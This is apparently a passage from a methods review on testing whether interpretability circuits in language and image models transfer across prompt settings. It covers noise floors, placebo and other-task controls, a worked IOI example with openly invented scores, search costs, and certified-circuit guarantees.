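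The corrupted prompts need to change the same thing in every setting. If a researcher changes only the repeated name in English but replaces all the names in French, patching will tend to find S-inhibition heads in English and name movers in French, even if the model treats the languages identically. For IOI with two people, Rai and colleagues always replaced the subject's second mention with a random name. Their version with three people has two subjects, so they had to replace two names, and comparisons with it also involve a slightly different corruption.

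Tuning the circuit search separately for each setting can cause similar problems. Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's threshold on prompts that mixed common and rare words, then used the same threshold for every frequency band.

### Every circuit in every setting

The next step is to find several circuits in each setting and score each of them in all the settings. The scores form a table, with a row for each setting where circuits were found and a column for each setting where they were tested. The fair comparison is between scores in the same column. If a circuit from another setting scores 0.80 and a circuit found in the tested setting scores 0.82, the first performs almost as well as the second, even if it scored 0.95 in its original setting.

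The shortfall is the own circuit's score minus the visitor's. To decide when a shortfall is too large to be noise, Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each setting:

1. Draw two new test sets, with replacement, from the setting's 200 test prompts.
2. Score the setting's own circuit on both and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the value that 95% of the differences fall below.

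A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two settings' floors. The median floor was 0.056, but floors ranged from 0.013 for one version of addition to 0.219 for one version of the box task. A fixed limit of 0.05, for example, would be lenient for that version of addition and far too strict for that version of the box task.

This floor may be too high. It compares scores on two separately drawn test sets, whereas the visitor and the own circuit are scored on the same prompts, so much of the luck in the choice of prompts may cancel out. A more direct method would repeatedly resample the prompts and score both circuits on each sample to get an interval for the shortfall itself.

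The floor also doesn't account for variation between searches. Suppose three searches in one setting find circuits that score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.79 on that setting's prompts. A circuit from another setting that scores 0.81 falls 0.09 short of the first, so it would fail with a floor of 0.05, even though it scores higher than the third, which was found in the right setting. Averaging over several searches and reporting their spread guards against this mistake.

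### Random, placebo and other-task circuits

The table so far shows whether circuits work in each other's settings, but not whether circuits with no connection to the task would work there too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains the general logic of a placebo test. Researchers run their usual analysis in a case where the effect should be absent, and if they still find it, they have reason to doubt the original result. For circuits, the choice of placebo determines which explanation the test can rule out:

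| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Random circuit with the same number of edges | Any circuit of this size would work |
| Random components of the same number and type | Any removal this large would do the same damage |
| Same components, patched from an irrelevant prompt | The patch works whatever information it carries |
| Circuit found on another task | The circuit consists of general-purpose parts |

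Random circuits are the easiest control to beat. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than the random ones would do this about 1% of the time. But they didn't require the random edges to connect, so the random circuits may not contain any path from the prompt to the answer.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent by reinforcement learning to search for circuits, tests "specificity" by comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size. This shows that the particular edges matter, but a circuit of general-purpose parts would pass too. Neither this test nor the four criteria of triangulation include a comparison with another task's circuit.

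*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two patching controls. The first patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The second patches the circuit's own heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different random tokens. If the second control restores the answer as well as the properly matched patch does, the heads must be carrying something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the rule. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the properly matched patch beats both controls.

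The effect in a control can also be too small to measure, which is why the comparison with heads outside the circuit failed in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. The interaction between two heads was distinguishable from numerical noise in all 281 runs on the published IOI circuit, but in only 111 of 268 control runs. The researchers therefore followed a rule they had set in advance and reported no ratio between the circuit and control interactions.

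Checklists don't settle which control to use. Lan and colleagues wrote a prompt for auditing claims about circuits with a language model, and one item is a check against "null baselines". Comparing the circuit with a random one would satisfy that item. Their example audit of a toy IOI explanation did find two other gaps. Nobody had tried several starting points for the search or different ways of breaking ties.

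### A worked example

Suppose a researcher studies IOI in three settings: the original template, a reworded version, and a multiple-choice version that ends by asking whether A or B received the apple. The faithfulness scores in the table are invented, and each circuit score in the first three rows is an average over three extractions.

| Circuit found on | Tested on original | Tested on reworded | Tested on multiple choice |
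| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Reworded | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| *Noise floor* | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| *Best of 100 random circuits* | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| *Other task: colours of objects, multiple choice* | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The original circuit falls 0.89 − 0.86 = 0.03 short on reworded prompts, and the reworded circuit falls 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 short on original ones. Both shortfalls are below 0.05, the larger of the two floors, so these circuits transfer in both directions.

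The original circuit transfers to the multiple-choice setting, where it falls only 0.03 short. The multiple-choice circuit falls 0.35 short on original prompts and 0.37 short on reworded prompts, so by this rule it holds only in its own setting.

The random circuits don't change any of these verdicts, but the colours circuit does. It scores 0.79 on multiple-choice IOI, which is 0.05 below that setting's own circuit and within the floor of 0.06. By the same rule, a circuit for naming the colours of objects counts as transferring to IOI. The original circuit's score of 0.81 is therefore no longer evidence that the two formats share a mechanism for IOI. A general mechanism for finding an item in the text and choosing its letter may be enough to score highly in this setting. The score of 0.84 for that setting's own circuit is hard to interpret for the same reason.

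The transfer between original and reworded prompts still holds under this control, because the colours circuit scores only about 0.3 on either. The multiple-choice circuit fails under the rule, with scores of 0.55 and 0.52, but these are still well above the colours circuit's scores, so it probably contains some parts that are used for IOI in all three settings.

A circuit from one other task isn't enough for a firm conclusion, since a circuit from a different task might have scored 0.20 or 0.85. The researcher should use circuits from several tasks, preferably including one with the same format as IOI and one with the same kind of answer. Repeating the table with each circuit removed from an otherwise intact model would also help. If removing the colours circuit damages IOI as much as removing the IOI circuits does, stable damage across settings is weak evidence about IOI.

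### How many settings, prompts and searches

Comparing *k* settings takes *k* searches and *k*² tests. Repeating each search *m* times raises this to *mk* searches and *mk*² tests, not counting controls. The example above needs nine searches and 27 tests. Makou and colleagues' design needed 75 tests for each model.

No fixed number of settings can support a claim about all wordings, but a researcher can choose settings so that fewer are needed. Testing every combination of two name orders, two wordings and two languages takes eight settings. Changing one property at a time from a common starting point takes only four, and the researcher can trace a failure to one property. However, this smaller set can miss a failure that appears only when two properties change together.

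The noise floor shrinks with the square root of the number of test prompts, so halving a floor of 0.056 would take about 800 prompts instead of 200, and quartering it would take about 3,200. Testing more settings also produces more failures by chance, as with triangulation's worst-setting rule. If each of the 90 visiting scores from ten settings had a 2.5% chance of falling below the limit through noise alone, about two would do so on average.

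Makou and colleagues estimated that it takes two to five repeated extractions per frequency band to detect differences in edge overlap as small as theirs, which ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. With three extractions, the chance of detecting the difference was at least 89% in four of their five models. Larger differences would need fewer extractions.

The compute required depends mostly on the search method. Extraction with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours for the 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each, including the choice of thresholds. Repeating a search takes much less compute with gradient methods, because a researcher can save each prompt's scores and average them over a different sample. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 such searches in about 2.4 times the time of one. ACDC doesn't allow this kind of reuse, because each decision to delete an edge depends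 on the earlier ones.

### Certified circuits

Some recent methods replace estimates with mathematical guarantees. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs. They take an image and consider every input z within a small distance ε of it. The circuit passes if, for all of them,

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

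where f_G(z) is the network's output, f_C(z) is the output with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, and δ is the tolerance. Testing samples can't establish this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. Instead, the researchers connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output, to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

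A second guarantee covers the patch by keeping the input fixed and letting the activations outside the circuit take any values that a chosen range of inputs could produce. This addresses the worry that a circuit might look faithful only for one choice of replacement activations.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and a network that helps aircraft taxi. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by an ordinary search, which checked only sampled inputs, stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. All the certified circuits stayed within it, and they were only slightly larger. But on one set of photographs, the certified search took about 50 minutes on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for the ordinary search. Current verifiers can't handle the largest modern networks.

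A faster verifier still wouldn't extend the guarantee to arbitrary rewordings, because words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A language model's continuous inputs are its word vectors, and a small range around the vector for "gave" may contain no other word. A range wide enough to include "handed" would also include countless vectors that don't correspond to any text, and a good circuit might fail on those. Many rewordings also change the number of tokens, so no range would include them, however wide. The definition allows a separate range around each prompt on a list, so it could cover the rewordings someone has listed but not the rest.

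Anani and colleagues certify something different, which is that the search would select the same components if someone changed a few of its prompts. They delete each prompt with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. The guarantee covers any r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

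r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. Reaching r = 59 at the same τ requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run.

The formula supports a slightly weaker guarantee than the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged. When p = 0.6, 60% of the runs leave out any given prompt, so replacing that prompt can lower a component's selection rate by at most 0.4. A component selected in more than 95% of runs will therefore stay above 55%. It would still pass a majority vote, but it could fall below the 95% threshold and drop out of the certified circuit.

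The replacement prompts can be anything, including rewordings or sentences in French, but the guarantee doesn't cover a move to a new setting, because that replaces every prompt. Even r = 59 covers less than a tenth of a 600-prompt dataset. The guarantee also applies only to which components the search selects, not to how well they work on the new prompts.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small on a harder version of IOI, with prompts unlike those used in the search. Certified circuits reached an accuracy of 0.91, against 0.85 for ordinary EAP-IG circuits. The full model scored 0.79, so the more accurate circuits were further from the model's own behaviour.

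The same problem is clearer in their image results. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model got 7% right and the certified circuits got 94%. The researchers extracted each circuit for one class, such as crocodiles, and scored it only on photographs of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. Testing each circuit on photographs of other classes would show how much of the 94% came from a bias toward its own class.
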